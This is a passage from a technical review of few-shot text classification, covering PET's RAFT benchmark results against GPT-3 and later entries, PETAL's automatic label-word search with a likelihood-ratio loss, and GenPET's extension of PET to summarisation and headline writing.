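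Most of PET's lead over GPT-3 comes from banking queries, reading level and impact statements, the three tasks that Alex and colleagues single out as weak points for GPT-3. They suspect the cause was its short context window, which held 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The names of the 77 banking intents took up much of that space, and only one or two complete news articles would fit. On the other eight tasks, PET leads by an average of 0.9 points. PET was clearly better at these tasks as they stood in 2021, but this isn't good evidence that finetuning with patterns beats in-context learning when the examples fit in the prompt.

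### How much the result supports

The systematic-review task should not count towards the seven. In its training set, 49 of the 50 examples have the same label, and Schick and Schütze noticed that their models predicted a single class for all the unlabelled texts. They left the entry unchanged because the models already classified the training set perfectly, but they advise caution about this task. PET's score of 49.3 is exactly what Alex and colleagues report for always choosing the most common class. It implies that about 97% of the papers belong to one class, with an F1 of about 0.99 for that class and 0 for the other. A system that never finds a relevant paper is useless for screening, even if it outscores the crowd workers. Their score of 46.8 is hardly informative either, because a sample of 200 texts would contain only about six relevant papers.

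On hate speech, PET did worse than any other system in the table. It also did worse than GPT-Neo (55.4), a much smaller model than GPT-3, and a BART model that had seen no examples of the task (54.3). This one task accounts for more than half of the gap between PET's average score and that of the crowd workers. Schick and Schütze note that PET was comparatively weak on law and social media, but they could not use the benchmark to find out why.

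Without test labels, Schick and Schütze also couldn't test their design choices by rerunning the entry with one component removed, so nobody knows how much the second generation of banking models or the extra training contributed.

Another concern is that PET's final classifier trained on the test texts, using labels predicted by the other models. RAFT allows this, and it is realistic for someone with a fixed set of papers to screen. But a bank receives new queries every day, and RAFT doesn't measure how well the classifier handles texts it wasn't trained on.

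Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, tested whether a similar practice inflates scores. For 25 classification tasks, Dubey further pretrained BERT and GPT-2 on either the unlabelled test texts or other texts from the same source, then finetuned them on 50 or 100 labelled examples. The extra pretraining raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points on average, but the average gap between using test texts and using other texts was below half a point in every configuration. This is mildly reassuring for PET, though Dubey did not test PET, which also trains on predicted labels for the test texts.

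Alex and colleagues acknowledge that the test labels for all but two of RAFT's datasets are publicly available, though they discourage entrants from looking for them and say that finding them takes some effort. PET beat GPT-3 on both of the exceptions, by 17.8 points on impact statements and 4.7 on institution types, so its lead doesn't depend on the datasets with public labels. There is also no sign that Schick and Schütze used any of those labels.

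Whether this was a true few-shot result depends partly on the definition. Schick and Schütze used no RAFT labels beyond the 50 per task, but they chose their defaults using labelled results on three other datasets, which arguably puts the entry in the multi-distribution setting. RAFT at least tests those defaults on new tasks. It also avoids a weakness of the controlled experiments, which used label words from PET's own development. For RAFT, Schick and Schütze had to write label words for unfamiliar tasks, and PET still did well on several of them.

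### Later entries

Liu, Tam and colleagues reported a RAFT score of 75.8 for their method T-Few in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022). T-Few was the first method to pass the human baseline. It starts from T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as ALBERT. T0's developers had already finetuned it on many labelled datasets rewritten as prompts. T-Few keeps T0's parameters fixed and trains a small set of added numbers that scale the model's internal signals. Training takes about half an hour on one graphics card.

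T-Few's largest gains over PET were on terms of service (75.0 against 57.6), hate speech (58.6 against 48.3) and banking queries (69.5 against 59.3). Liu and colleagues call the overall result "super-human", which is true only in the sense that T-Few's average score beat that of non-expert crowd workers. T-Few still trailed the crowd workers on four tasks, including hate speech, where the gap was 13.6 points. Two of its biggest leads over them were on AI safety papers and terms of service, where expertise matters. Its average lead of 2.3 points is also not much larger than the uncertainty in the human average. If the standard error is about 4 points per task, it is about 4 / √11, or 1.2 points, for the average of 11 tasks.

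T-Few is more clearly a multi-distribution method than PET because it starts from T0, which had been trained on labelled data for many other tasks. Liu and colleagues also developed their settings on nine other datasets, then used the same recipe for every RAFT task, with some changes for the 77 banking classes. They write that cheating on RAFT is impossible because the test labels are not public, but the labels are private for only two of the 11 tasks.

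According to *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022), a version of SetFit based on RoBERTa also beat PET, by 1.7 points, and trailed T-Few by 4.5, which puts its score at about 71.3. It beat the crowd workers on seven tasks. SetFit uses no written instructions, so these results weaken the case that instructions are necessary for good few-shot performance, although PET and SetFit differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of instructions.

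A difference of 1.7 points is also hard to interpret because RAFT has only one training set per task. Dubey repeated each experiment on many random training sets and found no consistent effect of pretraining on test texts. Dubey then reanalysed the results 500 times, each time using one randomly selected training set per task. In 47% of these analyses, pretraining on test texts wrongly appeared to cause a clear gain or loss. Dubey recommends that few-shot benchmarks include several training sets per task.

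Researchers continued to submit entries in 2023, including one described in *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2023). The leaderboard then stopped working. Rieger, Ruckdeschel and Wiedemann (2024) say in *PETapter* that it had been under maintenance for some time and that their entry never received a score. In June 2026, the Hugging Face page of Ought, the nonprofit behind RAFT, still showed a runtime error for the leaderboard.

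As a result, no recent large language model has an official RAFT score. Current models would very likely do much better than GPT-3, and their context windows would easily hold all 50 examples. But a high score would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on web data may have seen the nine sets of public labels. The two datasets without public labels would give a cleaner test, but they have only 599 test texts between them.

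Unpublished data avoids this problem. Rieger and colleagues cite an experiment on unpublished German news sentences about arms deliveries to Ukraine. Their variant of PET trains small added modules instead of the whole model. With 272 labelled examples, it beat GPT-4, which was given none. GPT-4 did worse with up to 10 examples in its prompt than with none. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models would compare.

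### Predicting performance on a new task

Schick and Schütze think a major obstacle to using PET in practice is that users can't know in advance how well it will do on a given task. On RAFT, for example, PET scored 82.2 on drug side effects and 48.3 on hate speech, using much the same recipe for both.

The 50 labelled examples are too few to estimate accuracy reliably, even with cross-validation. Even if the user could set them all aside for testing, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 680 labels.

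Alex and colleagues' GPT-3 results give an idea of the size of the error. They used leave-one-out cross-validation on the 50 examples to choose how many to put in the prompt, and they published both the cross-validation scores and the final test scores, which differ by 8.5 points on average.

| Task | GPT-3, cross-validation | GPT-3, test |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | 78.9 | 57.4 |
| Hate speech | 71.8 | 52.6 |
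| Banking queries | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| Drug side effects | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| AI safety papers | 67.2 | 65.6 |

Part of the drop on terms of service probably comes from choosing the best of four settings and then reporting its score. The banking estimate was too low, presumably because leaving out one query often removed the only example of its intent. Cross-validation came within a few points on most of the other tasks, but a user would not know whether the estimate for their own task was that close.

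PET's results can also vary widely on a single task. Rieger and colleagues found that, with 250 labelled sentences from the Ukraine data, PET's F1 score for recognising arguments in favour of arms deliveries averaged 63, with a standard deviation of 13 across experiments. Their own variant averaged 62, with a standard deviation of 5. Training several models per pattern and restarting failed runs, as Schick and Schütze did, should reduce this spread.

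A method's average score on a benchmark doesn't solve the problem either. *Few-shot learning for sentence pair classification and its applications in software engineering* (2023) used the RAFT leaderboard to pick methods for software-engineering tasks and concluded that overall scores are not enough to compare methods. Those tasks involved pairs of sentences, which RAFT does not cover.

Schick and Schütze suggest calibration as one possible solution. When a calibrated model gives its predictions a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. Its average confidence on unlabelled texts would therefore estimate its accuracy. But PET deliberately flattens the probabilities used to train its final classifier, so the classifier's confidence is probably too low, and correcting it would require labels.

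A more recent approach outputs a set of possible labels for each text, large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. *CAOS* (2026) tested this on nine RAFT tasks with Llama2-7B and a target probability of 90%. The proposed method reached the target on seven tasks, and the comparison method did so on four. Such sets can show a user which texts need a human decision, but the user still has to check them because the proposed method missed the target on two tasks.

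The most dependable option is to label a random sample of texts after PET has classified them. A sample of 100 would give a margin of error of about 10 points. This sample would be too small to confirm near-human performance, but it would probably reveal a failure as large as the one on hate speech.

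## Choosing label words automatically and generating text from few examples

For RAFT, Schick and Schütze wrote every pattern and label word by hand. The earlier *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Schick, Schmid and Schütze, 2020) introduced PETAL ("PET with Automatic Labels"), which finds the verbalizer from 50 labelled examples but still needs handwritten patterns. A good label word has to describe the class, be a single entry in the model's vocabulary and be a word the model has learned well. A person who knows the task well may know little about the last two requirements.

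### Searching for words one label at a time

There are too many combinations of label words to try them all and keep the one that makes the 50 known labels most probable. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so a task with ten labels, such as Yahoo Questions, has 50,000¹⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁷.

Schick and Schütze had included a workaround called automatic verbalizer search in the first PET paper. It gives each label a random word, then repeatedly searches for better words, scoring each candidate by how well it works alongside the current words for the other labels. To make the result depend less on the starting words, it averages over 250 random assignments in each of five rounds. It worked poorly for three of Yahoo's ten labels and for all three labels of MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

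PETAL chooses a word for each label independently of the other labels' words. For "Health", it searches for a word that separates health questions from all the others. With 50,000 candidates for each of ten labels, that leaves 500,000 checks. These take little compute because a single run of the model on a text scores every word in the vocabulary.

Splitting the task this way makes the examples unbalanced. With five examples per label, "Health" has five positive examples and 45 negative ones. PETAL therefore gives each negative example a weight of 5/45, so that both groups count equally.

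### Why cross-entropy picks "the"

Let q be the probability of a candidate word in the blank for a given text, out of the whole vocabulary. The usual cross-entropy loss for that word is

CE = − Σ₊ log q − c Σ₋ log(1 − q)

where Σ₊ runs over the texts with the label, Σ₋ runs over the others, and c is the weight that balances the two groups. The word with the lowest loss wins.

The problem is that q is tiny for almost every word, because tens of thousands of words share the probability. So 1 − q is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the negative examples hardly affect the loss. The loss increases when a word is improbable in health questions, but hardly changes if the word is just as probable everywhere else.

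PETAL replaces each probability with a ratio, dividing the probability of the right answer by that of the wrong one:

LR = − Σ₊ log(q / (1 − q)) − c Σ₋ log((1 − q) / q)

Here is an invented case with one health question and one question about something else:

| Word | q, health question | q, other question | Cross-entropy loss | Likelihood-ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0 |
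| health | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | −4.6 |

Cross-entropy favours "the" because it is five times as probable as "health" in the health question. With the likelihood ratio, the two terms for "the" cancel. For "health", the positive example adds 4.6 and the negative one subtracts 9.2, so the ratio strongly favours "health".

The new loss differs slightly from the original goal. Schick and colleagues show that the full search would look for words that beat the strongest rival label, while PETAL looks for words that beat the average one. A word could therefore do well against eight of the other labels and still be poor at separating two similar ones.

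The likelihood ratio also has a weakness of its own. It ignores how probable a word is overall, so a word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million would beat "health" in the example above. PETAL limits this by filtering the candidates. It removes anything that isn't a real word and keeps the 10,000 most frequent words in the task's unlabelled texts. For each label, it then keeps the 1,000 words that best fit the blank in texts with that label. These are some of the top words for Yahoo:

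| Label | Cross-entropy | Likelihood ratio, all words | Likelihood ratio, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Your, the, reader | Patients, health, Health | health, Health, clinical |
| Science | Your, the, The | PLoS, biomedical, phylogen | scientists, Physics, scientist |
| Computer | reader, the, FAQ | toolbar, linux, gcc | Linux, hardware, software |
| Society | the, The, reader | Medieval, tradition, Biblical | Dictionary, historical, Bible |

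PETAL can also assign several words to a label and average their scores. This helps with a label like "Computer", since "hardware" and "software" each cover only part of it. Schick and colleagues used ten words per label in their main experiments.

### How good the automatic words are

They compared five methods, each with 50 labelled examples per dataset:

| Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI | Average |
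|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 44.8 | 82.1 | 52.5 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| PET, random words | 49.3 | 83.4 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 57.2 |
| PET, earlier automatic search | 55.2 | 85.0 | 58.2 | 52.6 | 62.8 |
| PETAL | 55.9 | 84.2 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| PET, handwritten words | 60.0 | 86.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

PETAL recovers 9.2 of the 11.9 points that PET loses when random label words replace handwritten ones. With random words, PET barely beats ordinary training, even though it still has its patterns and unlabelled texts. So nearly all of PET's advantage in this experiment depends on suitable label words.

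PETAL trails the handwritten words most on Yelp, by 4.1 points. This may be partly because it compares each word with the average rival, and neighbouring star ratings are easy to confuse.

On MNLI, PETAL failed to find sensible words for "neutral". Its pattern puts the blank between the two sentences. For contradictions it found "but", "yet" and "whereas", and for entailment it found "Yes" and "Sure", along with "Register" and "Alan". For "neutral", it suggested words such as "she", "god" and "Georgia", while the word chosen by hand was "Maybe". Probably no word typically joins two sentences that have no particular relation, so the search could only find coincidences in the examples.

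Yet PETAL scored only 1.5 points below the handwritten words on MNLI. Finetuning may explain this, since a model can learn to put an arbitrary word in the blank. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, tested several pairs of label words on film reviews, with 16 training examples per class. "Great" for positive and "terrible" for negative gave 92.7% accuracy, and swapping them gave 83.2%. "Cat" for positive and "dog" for negative gave 91.5%, and swapping them gave 86.2%. Irrelevant words can thus do little harm on an easy task with two classes. The random words in the PETAL experiment did much more harm, perhaps because those tasks have more classes and fewer examples of each.

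### Later methods and their development sets

Most of the later methods used extra labelled examples to make their choices. Gao and colleagues shortlist probable words for each class, finetune a model on each promising combination, and keep the one that does best on a development set as large as the training set. Perez and colleagues therefore count the method as using 32 labelled examples per class rather than 16. Gao and colleagues call PET's practice of choosing settings without a development set "shooting in the dark". Their automatically chosen words did better than handwritten ones on two of four tasks and worse on the other two. One of the combinations for SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, used "Hi" for entailment.

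Wang, Xu and McAuley (2022) proposed a simpler method, AMuLaP, in *Automatic Multi-Label Prompting*. It averages each word's probability over the training examples of each class, assigns the word to the class where that average is highest, and keeps the top few words per class. When words could be assigned to more than one class, the average score after finetuning fell from 66.8 to 56.9.

Wang and colleagues' results only weakly support their view that a development set is essential for choosing how many words to keep. Without finetuning, AMuLaP averaged 52.6 when they chose this number using the training examples and 52.9 when they used a development set. They don't report the same comparison with finetuning.

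They also reran PETAL on tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks. After finetuning, it averaged 63.4 with the likelihood ratio and 53.7 with cross-entropy, which supports the change of loss. Handwritten words averaged 64.3. Without finetuning, cross-entropy was slightly ahead, 47.1 to 44.4. This difference is small compared with the variation between training sets, but it could arise because the likelihood ratio tends to pick rarer words, which a model may need some training to use well.

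Thaminkaew, Lertvittayakumjorn and Vateekul (2023), in *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification*, reintroduced some human input. Their method, LAAV, puts the ordinary name of the class into the prompt, followed by "and". For positive film reviews, the prompt might end "It was good and ___", which steers the model towards related words. On AG's News with four training examples per class, LAAV reached a macro F1 of 81.1, compared with 79.1 for label words chosen by hand and 68.1 for PETAL. All the methods also had a validation set as large as the training set.

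In *Modeling Data Diversity for Joint Instance and Verbalizer Selection in Cold-Start Scenarios*, Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2025) start with no labels and choose the label words together with the examples for a person to label. Their method needed at most 44 annotations to get 16 examples per class, compared with 66 for random selection.

Searching for label words is less urgent with larger models, since they can use a full class name in a prompt. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without training examples, uses the same plain class descriptions for every model and tunes none of them. People who still want extra label words can get them from a language model. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a method for detecting implicit hate speech, a large language model generates the words and a filter removes those that don't distinguish the classes well.

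The form of the label can still matter after finetuning. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared single letters, full label names and a structured list as output formats for Mistral-7B. F1 ranged from 0.753 to 0.850 on one dataset and from 0.262 to 0.838 on another. Each figure comes from a single run, but the second range is too wide to be due to chance alone.

### GenPET: from labels to sentences

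PETAL extends PET within classification. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) extends PET to writing summaries and headlines. These tasks need no verbalizer because the output is already text. But PET's way of combining patterns doesn't work for them, because different sentences can't be meaningfully averaged.

Their method, GenPET, uses PEGASUS, a model with 568 million parameters that learned to write by reconstructing important sentences removed from documents. One part of the model, the encoder, reads the input. Another part, the decoder, writes the output one token at a time. GenPET has five steps:

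1. The user writes several instructions. Schick and Schütze used four per task, combining two patterns with two short prefixes, such as "E-Mail Subject:" and "E-Mail Topic:".
2. A single model trains on the labelled examples with all the instructions, seeing each example once per instruction.
3. For each of 1,000 unlabelled texts, this model writes one candidate output per instruction.
4. An untrained copy of PEGASUS scores the candidates. GenPET discards the worst 20% overall, then draws one of the remaining candidates for each text, favouring those with high scores.
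5. A final model trains on the chosen outputs. It sees only the input with a blank in front of it, so it needs no instructions afterwards.

The prefix goes into the decoder, so the model continues from "E-Mail Subject:" as if it had already written those words. In early experiments, text in the decoder influenced the output much more than text in the encoder. When the prefix was in the encoder, PEGASUS tended to ignore it and start an unrelated sentence.

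To score a candidate y for an input x, GenPET combines its probabilities under all k instructions:

s(y | x) = exp((1/k) Σ log pᵢ(y | x))

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is low if any one of them is very low. Suppose there are two instructions. One headline has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, and another has 0.09 and 0.0001. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.003, so GenPET picks the first headline 87% of the time, although the second has the highest single probability. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller.)

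GenPET uses the untrained scorer and the joint training in step 2 to prevent overfitting. Schick and Schütze trained PEGASUS on ten news summaries, one of which described Hugo Chávez as among "the most visible, vocal and controversial" leaders in Latin America. The phrase then appeared in 92 of 1,000 generated summaries, including ones about Mongolia and the state pension. The trained model rated the pension summary above 92% of all outputs, but the untrained model, which had not learned the phrase from the examples, rated it above only 24%. The summary still survived the 20% cut, but its lower score made GenPET less likely to choose it.

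### Results on six writing tasks

Schick and Schütze measured quality with Rouge-1, an F1 score for the overlap of single words between the output and a reference text. They averaged scores over three training sets of each size. The "blank only" version adds a blank before the input but no instructions.

| Task | Ordinary finetuning | Blank only | GenPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines (AESLC) | 9.37 | 16.53 | 27.19 |
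| News headlines (Gigaword) | 25.18 | 27.33 | 30.93 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 30.41 | 33.96 | 35.88 |
| Reddit post summaries | 18.48 | 19.78 | 22.43 |
| News summaries (Newsroom) | 25.59 | 29.91 | 34.48 |
| News highlights (CNN/DailyMail) | 37.54 | 37.88 | 38.91 |
| **Average, 10 examples** | **24.43** | **27.56** | **31.63** |
| **Average, 100 examples** | **31.87** | **32.93** | **34.45** |

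GenPET improved on ordinary finetuning in every task, but the gains varied widely. With 10 examples, email subject lines and Newsroom account for more than 60% of the total gain. The blank alone gives over 40% of the average gain, presumably because it makes the task more like PEGASUS's pretraining task.

The ablations cover three tasks with 10 examples each. Combining the instructions beat the best single instruction on all three. Training a separate model for each instruction lowered scores on all three, and scoring with the trained models instead of the untrained one lowered them on two. Moving the prefix into the encoder also lowered scores, though this version still beat the blank alone on two of the three tasks.

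As with PET, part of the gain may come from the unlabelled texts, which ordinary finetuning did not use. Schick and Schütze compared GenPET only with versions of PEGASUS, so the results don't show how it ranks among few-shot methods. Rouge-1 is also a poor guide to factual accuracy because it only counts shared words. In one example without training, the blank-only model changed "Friday" to "Monday" in a story about the dollar, an error that lowers the score only slightly.

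### Tuning, and the return to handwritten words

PETAL comes close to true few-shot learning by Perez and colleagues' standard. It uses the same 50 examples to find the words and train the models, without a development set. The main results use ten words per label, although three later worked best on the test data, which suggests the number wasn't chosen to fit that data. But PETAL inherits PET's settings, one of which Schick and Schütze had tuned on Yelp labels. Schick and colleagues also developed PETAL on the same datasets as PET, and compared two versions on the test data, one with separate words for each pattern and one with shared words. The 66.4 is the better version's score, but the other was close at 65.9.

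GenPET departs further from the standard. Schick and Schütze used a development set of 100 XSum examples and one training set of 10 to choose settings for all six tasks. They call this "a middle course" between using large development sets, as other work does, and using none. They tried three learning rates and chose the middle one. They set the 20% cut by reading generated texts and noticing that the worst fifth included random telephone numbers and repeated words.

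Strictly, then, GenPET's XSum results with 10 examples are tuned few-shot results, and those on the other five tasks are multi-distribution results. But the tuning probably doesn't explain the gains. The chosen learning rate was best for all the models, so ordinary finetuning benefited too. Without XSum, the average gain with 10 examples is 7.6 points, slightly more than the 7.2 for all six tasks. Early experiments also influenced the design of the method, and Schick and Schütze don't specify what data those experiments used.

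In their reply to Perez and colleagues, Schick and Schütze dropped the small development set and went back to handwritten label words. They explain that a task often has one natural choice, such as the category names in AG's News. For most RAFT tasks, rephrasing the instruction as a yes/no question made the words obvious. If a person can write suitable words in a minute, there is little reason to use PETAL, which lost 2.7 points on average.

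Automation would be more valuable where no good word comes to mind, but PETAL has trouble there too. Many of the intents in RAFT's banking task have no labelled example, so PETAL would have had no data from which to choose words for them. Thaminkaew and colleagues had a similar problem in Tagalog, where the label for "very bad" was not a single entry in the model's vocabulary. PETAL could still run, but it did worse than ordinary finetuning at all four training set sizes.

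The return to handwritten words on RAFT reflects what Schick and Schütze found practical. Nobody compared them with automatic words there, so it is unknown which would have scored higher. LAAV's results suggest that automatic search is better used to add to a person's words than to replace them. In the four languages where the comparison was possible, LAAV beat handwritten words alone in 15 of 16 tests.
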